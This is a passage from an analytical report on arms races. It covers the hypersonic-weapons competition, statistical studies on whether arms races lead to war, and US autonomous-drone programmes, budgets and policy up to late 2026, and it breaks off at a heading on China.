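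Each of the main competitors in hypersonic weapons has some grounds for saying that another started the race. The United States has worked on these weapons since the early 2000s, when it wanted to strike distant targets quickly without nuclear warheads. Russia's research goes back to the 1980s, but it sped up after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) traces China's programme to fears that American hypersonic weapons could destroy its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack and that American defences could then stop the few that survived. In one survey, more than half of the Chinese papers on the subject also referred to Russian programmes, so China was watching Russia as well as the United States.

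Russia announced in December 2019 that its nuclear-armed Avangard glider was in service on two long-range missiles. China was first with a glider suited to a regional war. It tested the DF-ZF at least nine times from 2014 and reportedly fielded it in 2020 on the DF-17, a missile with a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres, enough to reach American bases in Japan from the Chinese mainland. In August 2021, China reportedly put a glider into orbit on a Long March rocket and brought it down towards a target. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, while most American warning systems face north. The Chinese foreign ministry said it was a routine test of a space vehicle. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, called the test very close to a "Sputnik moment".

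Unlike the missile gap, the hypersonic gap was real. Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's research chief, said in 2018 that China had carried out twenty times as many hypersonic tests as the United States, and the weapons China was testing did go into service. It is less clear how much the gap matters. The Congressional Budget Office found in 2023 that hypersonic missiles could cost a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvrable warheads, and would probably be no more likely to get through unless the enemy had highly effective long-range defences. That same year, Ukraine used an American Patriot system to shoot down a Russian Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile often grouped with hypersonic weapons. Russia had claimed that no defence could stop it.

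The American response was expensive and uneven. In February 2020 the air force cancelled one of its two gliders because it could not afford both. It kept the other, ARRW, because a B-52 bomber could carry twice as many. ARRW failed its first three flight tests and another in March 2023. The air force stopped asking for research money, called the programme complete, and then asked for $387 million in the 2026 budget to buy the missile. The navy dropped a hypersonic anti-ship missile, HALO, in 2024 because of its cost. The Pentagon's overall request for hypersonic weapons fell from $6.9 billion for 2025 to $3.9 billion for 2026. As of August 2025, it had not committed to a long-term purchase of any hypersonic weapon and was still paying for prototypes.

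The army's Dark Eagle, a truck-launched glider with a range of about 2,800 kilometres, is the closest to service. The army had planned to field the first battery, with eight missiles, in the 2023 fiscal year. A booster failed in October 2021, the complete missile failed in June 2022, and the first full success came in June 2024. Further successful launches followed, most recently in March 2026, but factory problems delayed the missiles. The first battery is more than two years late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), and on 20 March 2026 an army official was still promising that its missiles would arrive soon. Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) reported that by the end of April commanders had asked to send the weapon to the Middle East for possible use against Iran. The United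 States justified the weapon largely by pointing to China and Russia, but may first fire it at Iran.

The Pentagon now wants far more hypersonic missiles. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency*, reports that the navy plans to buy 4,500 intermediate-range hypersonic missiles by the 2031 fiscal year for $10.1 billion, or about $2.2 million each. In its 2024 budget, the navy had asked for $304 million to buy eight of the missile it shares with the army, or $38 million each. The new plan must therefore depend on a much cheaper type of weapon, and the record since 2020 gives little reason to expect it on time.

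Whether the competition in gliders is an arms race depends on which weapons are compared. Many analysts call it one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), because each country seems to want to deploy the weapons first. They disagree about who is ahead, since China and Russia have fielded gliders while the United States has accelerated and widened its programmes. Admiral Charles Richard, who then commanded American nuclear forces, said in 2020 that it was a competition like any other in military affairs, and did not call it a race. Others argue that Russia and China are responding to American missile defences, not American gliders.

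The last reading fits the Chinese programme best. Many Chinese and Russian gliders can carry nuclear warheads. The United States says its own will not, so they must be far more accurate and are harder to build. If the United States had cancelled every glider it was developing, China would still have had a reason to build some. The Pentagon wants gliders to hit the air and missile defences that China uses to keep American forces at a distance, but its interest also rose because of Chinese and Russian tests. It is also developing defences against gliders, including the planned Golden Dome system, which give China a further reason to build weapons that can get past them. The two countries are reacting to each other, but each is often reacting to a different kind of weapon from the one it builds.

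### Copying, error and software

In all these competitions except the wartime race for the bomb, the rival set out to build the same type of weapon, usually within a few years.

| Weapon | First to have it | Rival | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship, in service | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
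| ICBM, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 year |
| MIRVs, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years |
| Hypersonic glider for regional war, in service | China, 2020 | United States, expected 2026 | About 6 years |

In earlier races, rivals were slow to catch up mostly because they had to build physical things, such as shipyards, reactors, wind tunnels and test ranges. Soviet scientists got a bomb design from spies but still had to find uranium and build a reactor. With software, the delay could be much shorter, because a thief can copy a target-recognition program in minutes and much of the underlying research is public or comes from civilian companies. The rival would still need drones to run the program on, chips to train it and images of the right targets, so the copy might work badly at first. A lead in autonomy could therefore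 be shorter than Britain's lead in dreadnoughts, while a lead in drone production might last for years.

The alarms that did most to increase spending, in Britain in 1909 and in the United States during the missile gap, were overestimates by the country that was ahead. An admiral may lose a war by underestimating an enemy but only wastes money by overestimating one, and the overestimate usually gets him more ships. The record is somewhat biased, because historians write more about false alarms than about quiet, accurate estimates, and the Americans did underestimate how soon the Soviets would have their first bomb. Still, overestimates are a real danger with autonomous weapons, because governments have good reason to boast about AI and can do so as easily as Khrushchev boasted about missiles.

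Correcting an error like the missile gap would be harder with software. Satellites ended the missile gap because an ICBM launch site was too big to hide. MIRVs were harder to detect, since a missile with three warheads looks much like a missile with one, but the other side could still watch the flight tests, in which the bus had to release warheads one after another over an ocean or a distant range. A drone that picks its own targets can be tested in a simulator, or on a training ground where it looks the same in flight as a remotely controlled one. A government worried about a rival's autonomous weapons may have no evidence like the satellite photographs of 1961, and may not believe its rival's denials.

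Cost limited the earlier races more reliably than trust did. Germany gave up on dreadnoughts when it needed the money for its army, and Congress cut the number of Peacekeeper missiles to a quarter of the original plan. Drones, ships and data centres are also expensive, so budgets will limit how many autonomous weapons either country can buy. But if a cheap software update made existing drones autonomous, a finance minister would have no obvious point at which to object.

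The older cases give mixed support to de Garis's view that nobody will be able to stop. The Manhattan Project and the American MIRV programme both continued after their main stated reason had gone, but Germany abandoned its naval race and the United States has cancelled several hypersonic missiles. Software is easier to change back than hardware. Germany could not turn half-built battleships into army divisions, and a navy that scraps a ship needs years to replace it. An army that has made its drones autonomous can put people back in control with another update, which could make restraint easier to try, but it can reverse that update just as quickly when it stops trusting the other side.

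## Do arms races end in war?

Britain and Germany went to war after their naval race, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not after their much larger nuclear race. Two cases are too few to tell how dangerous arms races are, so political scientists have studied many more since the late 1970s. Most use the Correlates of War project, a database of wars and lesser confrontations since 1816. It includes "militarised disputes", in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most of these disputes end without a war. Researchers usually test whether a dispute is more likely to become a war when both sides were arming quickly beforehand.

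### Wallace's 99 disputes

The debate began with Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each state's arms spending, worked out how fast it was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two sides' rates together. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war, and might well play a central part in causing it.

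His index could wrongly classify one country's build-up as a race. If one state's spending grew by 50 per cent a year and the other's by 2 per cent, the product of the two rates would be the same as if both grew by 10 per cent.

Wallace also counted each pair of states in a large war as a separate case. In August 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary went to war with Britain, France, Russia and Japan, which makes eight pairs of major powers. If all six were rearming, that one war could add eight cases of arms races that ended in war, even though a single crisis in the Balkans set off the fighting and Japan was hardly arming against Austria-Hungary. Wallace even included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years after the Second World War began.

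### Diehl and Sample count again

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate the result with serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. He combined pairs of states that fought in the same war into one case, and counted an arms race only if both sides' military spending had risen by at least 8 per cent a year over the previous three years. He found that 23 per cent of disputes with an arms race ended in war, against 12 per cent of those without one. A gap this large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

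| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's table has 12 wars and Wallace's has 26. Even if all 14 missing wars were duplicates from Wallace's arms-race column, he would still have had 9 wars after 14 races, or 64 per cent, against 4 per cent for the other disputes. Splitting the world wars into pairs therefore inflated Wallace's result but can't explain all of it. Much of the remaining difference must come from how Diehl and Wallace decided what counted as an arms race.

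Diehl's study does not show that arms races are harmless, because it covers only 13 races, and the true share that end in war could be anything from about 5 to 50 per cent. His 8 per cent rule also misses slower build-ups that last a decade.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested the link between arming and war by combining different measures of an arms race with different lists of disputes. One measure was Diehl's, and another, by Michael Horn, compared each state's recent spending growth with its own usual pace. The link was positive and statistically significant in every combination, and it hardly changed when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. The figures in the table use Diehl's measure and all militarised disputes between major powers. If arms races made no difference, a gap that wide would appear by chance about once in 3,000 tries. But only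 14 of her 53 disputes after an arms race became wars, or 26 per cent, so Wallace's 82 per cent was far too high.

### Does arming cause the wars?

Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if states arm because they expect a war that would have come anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 55 of Sample's 257 disputes were grave, each with a 40 per cent chance of war, and the other 202 were minor, each with a 4 per cent chance. Suppose too that states could tell the difference, and raced before 32 of the grave disputes but only 21 of the minor ones. If arming had no effect, about 14 of the 53 disputes with races and about 16 of the 204 without would become wars, close to the 14 and 17 that Sample found.

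No dataset records how serious a dispute looked to the governments at the time, so nobody can rule this example out. Toby Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* makes it more plausible, because it found that arms races are most likely when the stakes are high and the two sides are uncertain about each other. Under Fearon's theory of war, which assumes that states bluff about their strength, wars would be likely under much the same conditions.

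Sample later took up the objection in *Anticipating War?* (2016) and concluded that states do anticipate war, but that this is theoretically trivial when the war grows out of an existing territorial conflict. Two countries that have quarrelled over a province for decades will naturally prepare to fight over it. The harder question is whether preparing makes them more likely to fight. Nioutsikos, who studied Greece and Turkey, describes research on such pairs as at a stalemate because motives are so hard to capture.

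A different bias could make arms races look more dangerous than they are. Wallace, Diehl and Sample all started from disputes, so they left out any arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and have 20 disputes and 5 wars, while 100 other pairs don't race and have 80 disputes and 8 wars. The racers' disputes end in war more often (25 per cent against 10 per cent), even though the racers fight fewer wars (5 against 8).

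Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by taking pairs of strategic rivals between 1816 and 1993 and identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Pairs in arms races had more disputes and more wars, the opposite of what we would expect if arms races deterred conflict. The link held when they used a selection model, which estimates the chance of a dispute and the chance of war together, to allow for hostility that might cause both the arming and the fighting.

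Their study is the best evidence that arms races do not keep the peace, though it can't fully distinguish an arms race from a sudden worsening of a rivalry, such as when Hitler came to power. But an arms race preceded only 13 of the 79 wars in their data, as Richard Stoll noted in a 2017 review.

Formal theory gives little reason to expect a fixed relationship between arms races and war. In *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman modelled a conflict as a sequence of moves by two states and found that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. In some circumstances, the lack of a race can lead to violence.

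### Old rivals and new ones

Arms races seem more likely to lead to war between states that have clashed many times. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) studied rivalries from 1816 to 2000 and found that an arms race made war more likely in "locked-in" rivalries, those with a long record of disputes. Two states in their first quarrel may treat a build-up as a bargaining move, whereas old enemies tend to see it as preparation for the next conflict. Sample (2012) disagreed, finding that mutual build-ups made war more likely between rivals and non-rivals alike.

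The United States and China are probably old rivals by this standard. They fought each other in Korea, had crises over Taiwan in 1954–55, 1958 and 1995–96, and quarrelled in 2001 after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. If Rider and his colleagues are right, an arms race between them is more likely to end in war than one between countries with a short history of conflict.

Arms races may also combine with other causes of war. *Assessing the Steps to War* (Senese and Vasquez, 2005) tested the idea that war becomes steadily more likely as states with a territorial dispute also form alliances, clash repeatedly and build up their forces against each other. The United States and China have taken most of these steps, though their territorial dispute is less typical because the United States does not claim Taiwan. If the theory is correct, settling the dispute over Taiwan would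 reduce the risk of war more than limiting drones would, because the sequence starts with territory.

### The record since 1945

In Sample's own work from around 2000 and in several other studies, the link between arms races and war among major powers largely disappears after 1945. There are hardly any wars to measure, because major powers have fought each other only once since then, in Korea. At the time, China had no nuclear weapons and the United States had recently cut its army instead of building it up.

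Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito argued that a nuclear arms race can make both sides safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to do its enemy unbearable damage, and a surprise attack would destroy half its force. With 150 missiles it would keep only 75 and might invite an attack, but with 300 it would keep 150, enough to deter any sensible enemy. In this example, building up from 150 to 300 missiles makes war less likely, and disarming back to 150 makes it more likely. *Arms Races and War Initiation* (1986) objects that the result depends on questionable assumptions about nuclear war and about what would start or deter a nuclear attack. The argument also applies poorly to autonomous weapons, because drones that survive an attack can sink ships and hit airfields but cannot threaten to destroy a country.

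*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, tests the effect of military spending on conflict in a much wider sample of 161 countries over 75 years. It finds that higher spending did not make conflict more likely in the next two or three years. A 12 per cent rise, about the average annual change, was associated with a 2 per cent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in some conflict about 26 per cent of the time, so this is a fall to roughly 25.5 per cent.

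Benmelech and Monteiro expected their method to exaggerate the danger of arming, because governments spend more when they see a war coming. They therefore treat the small reduction in conflict they found as a minimum. But economic growth could bias the result the other way, since it gives a government more to spend on its army and also makes rebellion less likely. Most of the conflicts were internal, and spending had no clear effect on wars between states. The same rise in spending went with 3.6 per cent less conflict in democracies but 0.84 per cent more in autocracies, which is not reassuring about a race between the United States and China.

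When the two economists looked at pairs of countries, they again found no significant effect on direct fighting. When they included indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies, they found less conflict ten years later. This analysis uses 61 conflicts and adds the two countries' spending together, so a build-up by one looks the same as a race between both.

### Two nuclear powers racing in drones

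Few of the pairs in these studies resemble the United States and China. Only three pairs of nuclear-armed rivals have clearly built up forces against each other for years: the United States and the Soviet Union, the Soviet Union and China along their border from the 1960s, and India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other in border clashes in 1969, but the deaths fell short of the 1,000 that researchers usually require for a war. India and Pakistan passed that number at Kargil in 1999, after Pakistani soldiers crossed into Indian-held mountains in Kashmir, but the cause was a territorial dispute much older than either country's nuclear arsenal.

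One war among three pairs is almost useless as a forecast, because even if the three were a random sample, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 1 and 90 per cent. Sample's 26 per cent is no better a guide to the risk from an American–Chinese race, because most of her cases predate nuclear weapons and her figure is the chance of war once a dispute has begun. But Kargil shows that nuclear weapons can fail to prevent a limited conventional war over disputed territory, the kind of war American and Chinese planners prepare for around Taiwan.

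By Diehl's measure, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2024. According to SIPRI, American military spending grew by 5.7 per cent that year and Chinese spending by 7.0 per cent, both below his 8 per cent threshold. A race in autonomous weapons could still be under way, because drones and software make up a small part of either budget. The older studies would also have missed such a race, since they measure whole budgets or numbers of soldiers. By the second measure, an army that replaces soldiers with robots might appear to be disarming.

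Uncrewed weapons may also change how disputes begin and grow. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that it would have killed about 150 people in return for an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But a commander who risks no pilot may send aircraft closer to the other side's coast, causing more disputes. If drones doubled the number of disputes and halved the chance that each became a war, the overall risk of war would stay the same. Neither effect can be estimated from the statistical record, because nearly all the disputes in it involved crewed ships, aircraft or troops.

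## What autonomous weapons and robots is the United States building?

The United States is trying to buy far more uncrewed aircraft and boats than before, but a person still steers most of them or chooses what they attack. Its most autonomous new machines, such as jets that fly alongside crewed fighters, are still in testing. The drones that troops have received in large numbers are mostly small and simple.

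### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous machines within 18 to 24 months. It was meant to keep pace with China, as Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*. It had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study. Most were Switchblades, small flying bombs that circle until an operator picks a target. Each costs about $100,000, while many Ukrainian attack drones cost less than $1,000.

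Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that procedure had held it back. The programme had no budget line, so it used the armed services' money, and the services insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and then one office managed the Switchblade aircraft while another managed its explosive charge.

Replicator's work passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the department placed under Special Operations Command in 2025. The group handles larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, and a separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys the smallest drones. Senator Roger Wicker described this division of work at a hearing, according to Verkkouutiset's *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*.

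The department has kept reorganising since then. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would buy uncrewed machines and help the forces use them. He presented it largely as a lesson from Ukraine (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two weeks later an assistant secretary said that a new task force would absorb the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

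The officials preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command want it to start work by 1 October 2027 and plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that they will rely on powers Hegseth can delegate if Congress does not pass the law a full command needs. A single headquarters could prevent the split responsibilities that slowed Replicator. But officials have moved this work several times in three years, and each move takes time they could have spent buying drones.

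### Small drones and cheap attack drones

Drone Dominance holds contests, called Gauntlets, and gives the winning companies orders from a fund of just over $1 billion. The original plan was to buy about 30,000 drones at roughly $5,000 each in the first round, and far more in later rounds at about half that price. A Ukrainian drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, won the first contest with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. A pilot steers it all the way to the target through a fibre-optic cable, so it avoids radio jamming without autonomy.

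A second contest in September included long-range attack drones. Vector, a Utah start-up, came fourth in that class, which earns it an order for 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. An order of that size with a young company is little indication of how soon soldiers will have the drones.

By late November 2026 the army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that soldiers launch from aircraft, vehicles or the ground to scout, jam or attack. Eleven divisions and three task forces received roughly 100 each, and a twelfth division was due to receive its drones in December. The army also aims to make and buy millions of drones within two or three years through SkyFoundry, a partnership with industry.

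The fastest programme produced LUCAS, the copy of Iran's Shahed attack drone. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025. American forces first used the drone in combat less than a year later, in March 2026, against Iran, according to Verkkouutiset. Shahed-type drones normally fly without a pilot to coordinates that a person entered before launch, so they don't choose their own targets.

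AI played a larger part in the Iran war through software that helps people choose targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day, with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. Steckler cites an intelligence official's estimate that image recognition had raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000. That is one target every 17 seconds around the clock, though many people share the work. Maven doesn't fire anything itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but it reduces the time people can spend on each decision.

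### Fighter drones, ships and ground robots

The air force calls its fighter drones Collaborative Combat Aircraft. A pilot in a crewed fighter gives one of these jets a task, such as scouting ahead or carrying extra missiles, and its software works out how to fly it. In 2024 the air force chose two companies to build the first versions. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, known as Fury, followed in October. The air force has talked of buying 100 to 150 of the first generation and eventually 1,000 or more, each at a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35. Its 2026 budget request included about $800 million for the program.

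Fury carried out the programme's first live-fire test in July 2026. In November General Kenneth Wilsbach, the air force's chief of staff, listed teamwork between these drones and the crewed F-22 fighter among the service's advances. The air force says a person will decide when the drones use weapons. The drones could keep flying if the radio link to that person failed, so keeping to the rule will depend partly on what their software does then.

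The navy has tested uncrewed ships for a decade. In 2023 four of them crossed the Pacific, steering themselves for most of the voyage, with people ready to take over. Smaller boats are closer to regular use, and Reuters reported in March 2026 that uncrewed speedboats were patrolling during the war with Iran. In a 2025 trial off California, though, one boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck. The navy's large uncrewed submarine, Boeing's Orca, ran at least three years late, according to government auditors. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, which builds uncrewed ships, told Steckler that if a seagull flies into an engine intake, a crew can clear it out, but an uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to do it.

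Ground robots receive the least money and have made the least progress. The army has bought wheeled carriers that haul a squad's equipment, but in 2025 it cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an armed machine that would have driven ahead of crewed tanks. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll objected to its cost, since a drone worth about $800 could destroy a vehicle worth about $3 million. The closest thing to de Garis's soldier robot is the Phantom, a two-legged machine made by Foundation, a San Francisco start-up. The company says it has research contracts with the American armed forces and sent two Phantoms to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. Two prototypes show some interest in such robots but are not evidence of a build-up.

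| Machine | Who chooses the target | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships' close-in defensive guns | The gun, once the crew switches it on | In service for decades; used in combat |
| Switchblade (Replicator) | Operator | Hundreds delivered; Ukraine has used it in combat |
| LUCAS attack drone | A person, before launch | Used in combat against Iran |
| Army launched effects | Soldier, if the drone is armed | Nearly 1,500 delivered |
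| Drone Dominance drones | Pilot, for the first winner | Tested in contests; orders placed |
| Fighter drones | A person, according to the air force | Tested, including live fire |
| Small uncrewed boats | Operator | Bought; patrols during the Iran war |
| Large uncrewed ships | Operator, if armed | Prototypes tested |
| Armed ground vehicles | Operator | Main programme cancelled in 2025 |

Only the ships' guns, the oldest machines in the table, clearly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

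### The money

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own heading in its budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September 2026. It requested $13.4 billion under that heading, about 1.3 per cent of a total defence request of roughly $1 trillion. Aircraft accounted for $9.4 billion, surface vessels for $1.7 billion, underwater craft for about $0.7 billion and ground vehicles for $0.2 billion. Most of the remainder was for software.

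The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production in 2027, out of a defence total of about $1.45 trillion, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The money, 3.7 per cent of the total, would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group had $225.9 million in 2026, so its budget would grow 237-fold.

That comparison exaggerates the change. A Pentagon official said the request covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The better baseline is therefore $13.4 billion, which makes the rise about fourfold, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same programmes. The department would also have up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that is $10.7 billion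 a year, less than the 2026 figure, but the official said spending would be heaviest in the early years.

Congress is unlikely to approve anything close to the full sum. The administration put the drone money in a $350 billion package that it hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Democrats then won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has since acknowledged that the package will probably not pass. He still hopes to find the money by other means.

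Senators of both parties do want more drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee added $3 billion for the group to its ordinary spending bill, about an eighteenth of what the administration wanted. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee says that the Pentagon is too slow to buy new technology and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not fix this. Even the smaller sum is uncertain, because Congress may fund the Pentagon for the whole year with a stopgap law, which would normally hold spending near the previous year's level and prevent new programmes from starting. The new command's funding is also uncertain, because its start-up money was in the reconciliation package too, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

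### The AI strategy and the rule on autonomous weapons

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and says that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect AI. The strategy sets up seven projects with short deadlines. Three concern fighting: Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies try out new tactics with AI; Agent Network, which applies AI to battle planning and targeting; and Ender's Foundry, which builds simulations. The other four cover intelligence and office work. Most of the strategy is therefore about software for decision-makers, and much of it could succeed without new robots.

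Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, governs the weapons themselves. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an adaptive enemy. A group of senior officials must approve the design of most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces receive them.

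The directive forbids no type of autonomous weapon. A commander could satisfy it by judging that a weapon is suitable for a certain area and time and then letting it find its own targets, although people often read it as requiring a human to approve each attack. Several types of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including those that home in on a target an operator has selected and human-supervised ones that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The directive is the department's own policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

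Steckler calls the wording deliberately loose, and outsiders can do little to check how officials apply it. In 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under review. The Trump administration kept the directive but required the department to update it by September 2026. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed only an update, though people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Senators were also working on limits, and one panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

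Military planners are already preparing for more autonomy. In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing the change. The new text foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The guidance says that fast wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems, but it also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. That can be true of its current systems, since the guidance is about future ones.

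### Why plans run ahead of what the forces have

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and oversight by commanders. He relies on interviews and individual cases, so he can't measure how much each obstacle matters, but his cases explain why more money would not quickly produce a robot army.

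American industry is the main limit on how many of these weapons the country can build. At the rate Ukraine launches drones, about 9,000 a day, the US Army's launched effects would run out in about four hours. Chinese companies make 90 per cent of the drones on the American commercial market, and the law restricts Chinese parts in American weapons. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". American factory workers earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. Companies that build uncrewed ships are also competing for engines with AI data centres, which buy the same models for their generators.

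Congress can also keep the military spending money on older machines. The air force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and spend the money on something better able to survive enemy jamming. Appropriators have repeatedly refused because they disliked the plans for replacing it.

Autonomy is hardest to achieve in small drones, which the Pentagon most wants to buy in bulk. A cheap drone can carry only a small battery and computer, and the best object-detection programs for such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions. The software must also tell a working tank from a wrecked one, and there are few low-altitude battlefield images to train it on. Ukrainian companies have made progress with a narrower task, in which a pilot selects the target and software guides the drone to it even if the radio link fails. One company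 sells such a module for $300, and Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

A jet like Fury has room for better sensors and computers, so Steckler thinks capable autonomy for it is close. He expects the United States to end up with many cheap drones that people steer and far fewer large autonomous ones, which is already close to the mix in the table above.

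Larger machines take years to test. The navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it within a year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019 and decided to give it up in 2024. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its testing office's staff by nearly three-quarters and its budget by 80 per cent. The cuts may speed up approvals, but Steckler argues that soldiers won't use machines they don't trust. In 2024, while the navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, one warship captain put off an AI software update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

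From about 2014 until 2025, the army tried to pair its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Pilots were too busy to manage the drones, which could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left them behind when they went to war. The army still praised the scheme in its own publications, and a squadron in which Steckler served won an award partly for its commitment to it. Counting deliveries would have made the scheme look like a success, because delivered weapons can go unused.

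Human approval slows armed drones further. Pilots told Steckler they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. These delays give commanders who want the speed of autonomous weapons a reason to shorten the checks or hand them to software. Steckler recommends modernising testing and oversight but keeping a person responsible for the use of force.

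De Garis expected fear of a rival to push a defence ministry past obstacles like these. The Pentagon made competition with China a top priority in 2018, five years before it launched Replicator, but the programme still missed its target by a wide margin. Steckler thinks that an all-out war with a country like China would remove most of the barriers. Ukraine, for example, cut its approval time for new drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Judging by LUCAS, less pressure may be enough when the design is simple and already proven in combat by someone else. But a war with China would also cut off the Chinese batteries and rare-earth minerals that American drone makers still depend on, and Steckler doubts that the United States could replace them quickly.

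## What autonomous weapons and robots is China building?

The PLA can buy most of its drone parts at home, so it should be able to buy drones in bulk more easily than the Pentagon. Its programmes are much harder to study than American ones, because Congress publishes American defence budgets and government auditors criticise weapons by name. Foreigners learn about Chinese weapons mainly from parades, state television, notices to suppliers and the estimates of intelligence agencies, which give little idea of how well a weapon works.

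### From mechanised to "intelligentised" warfare

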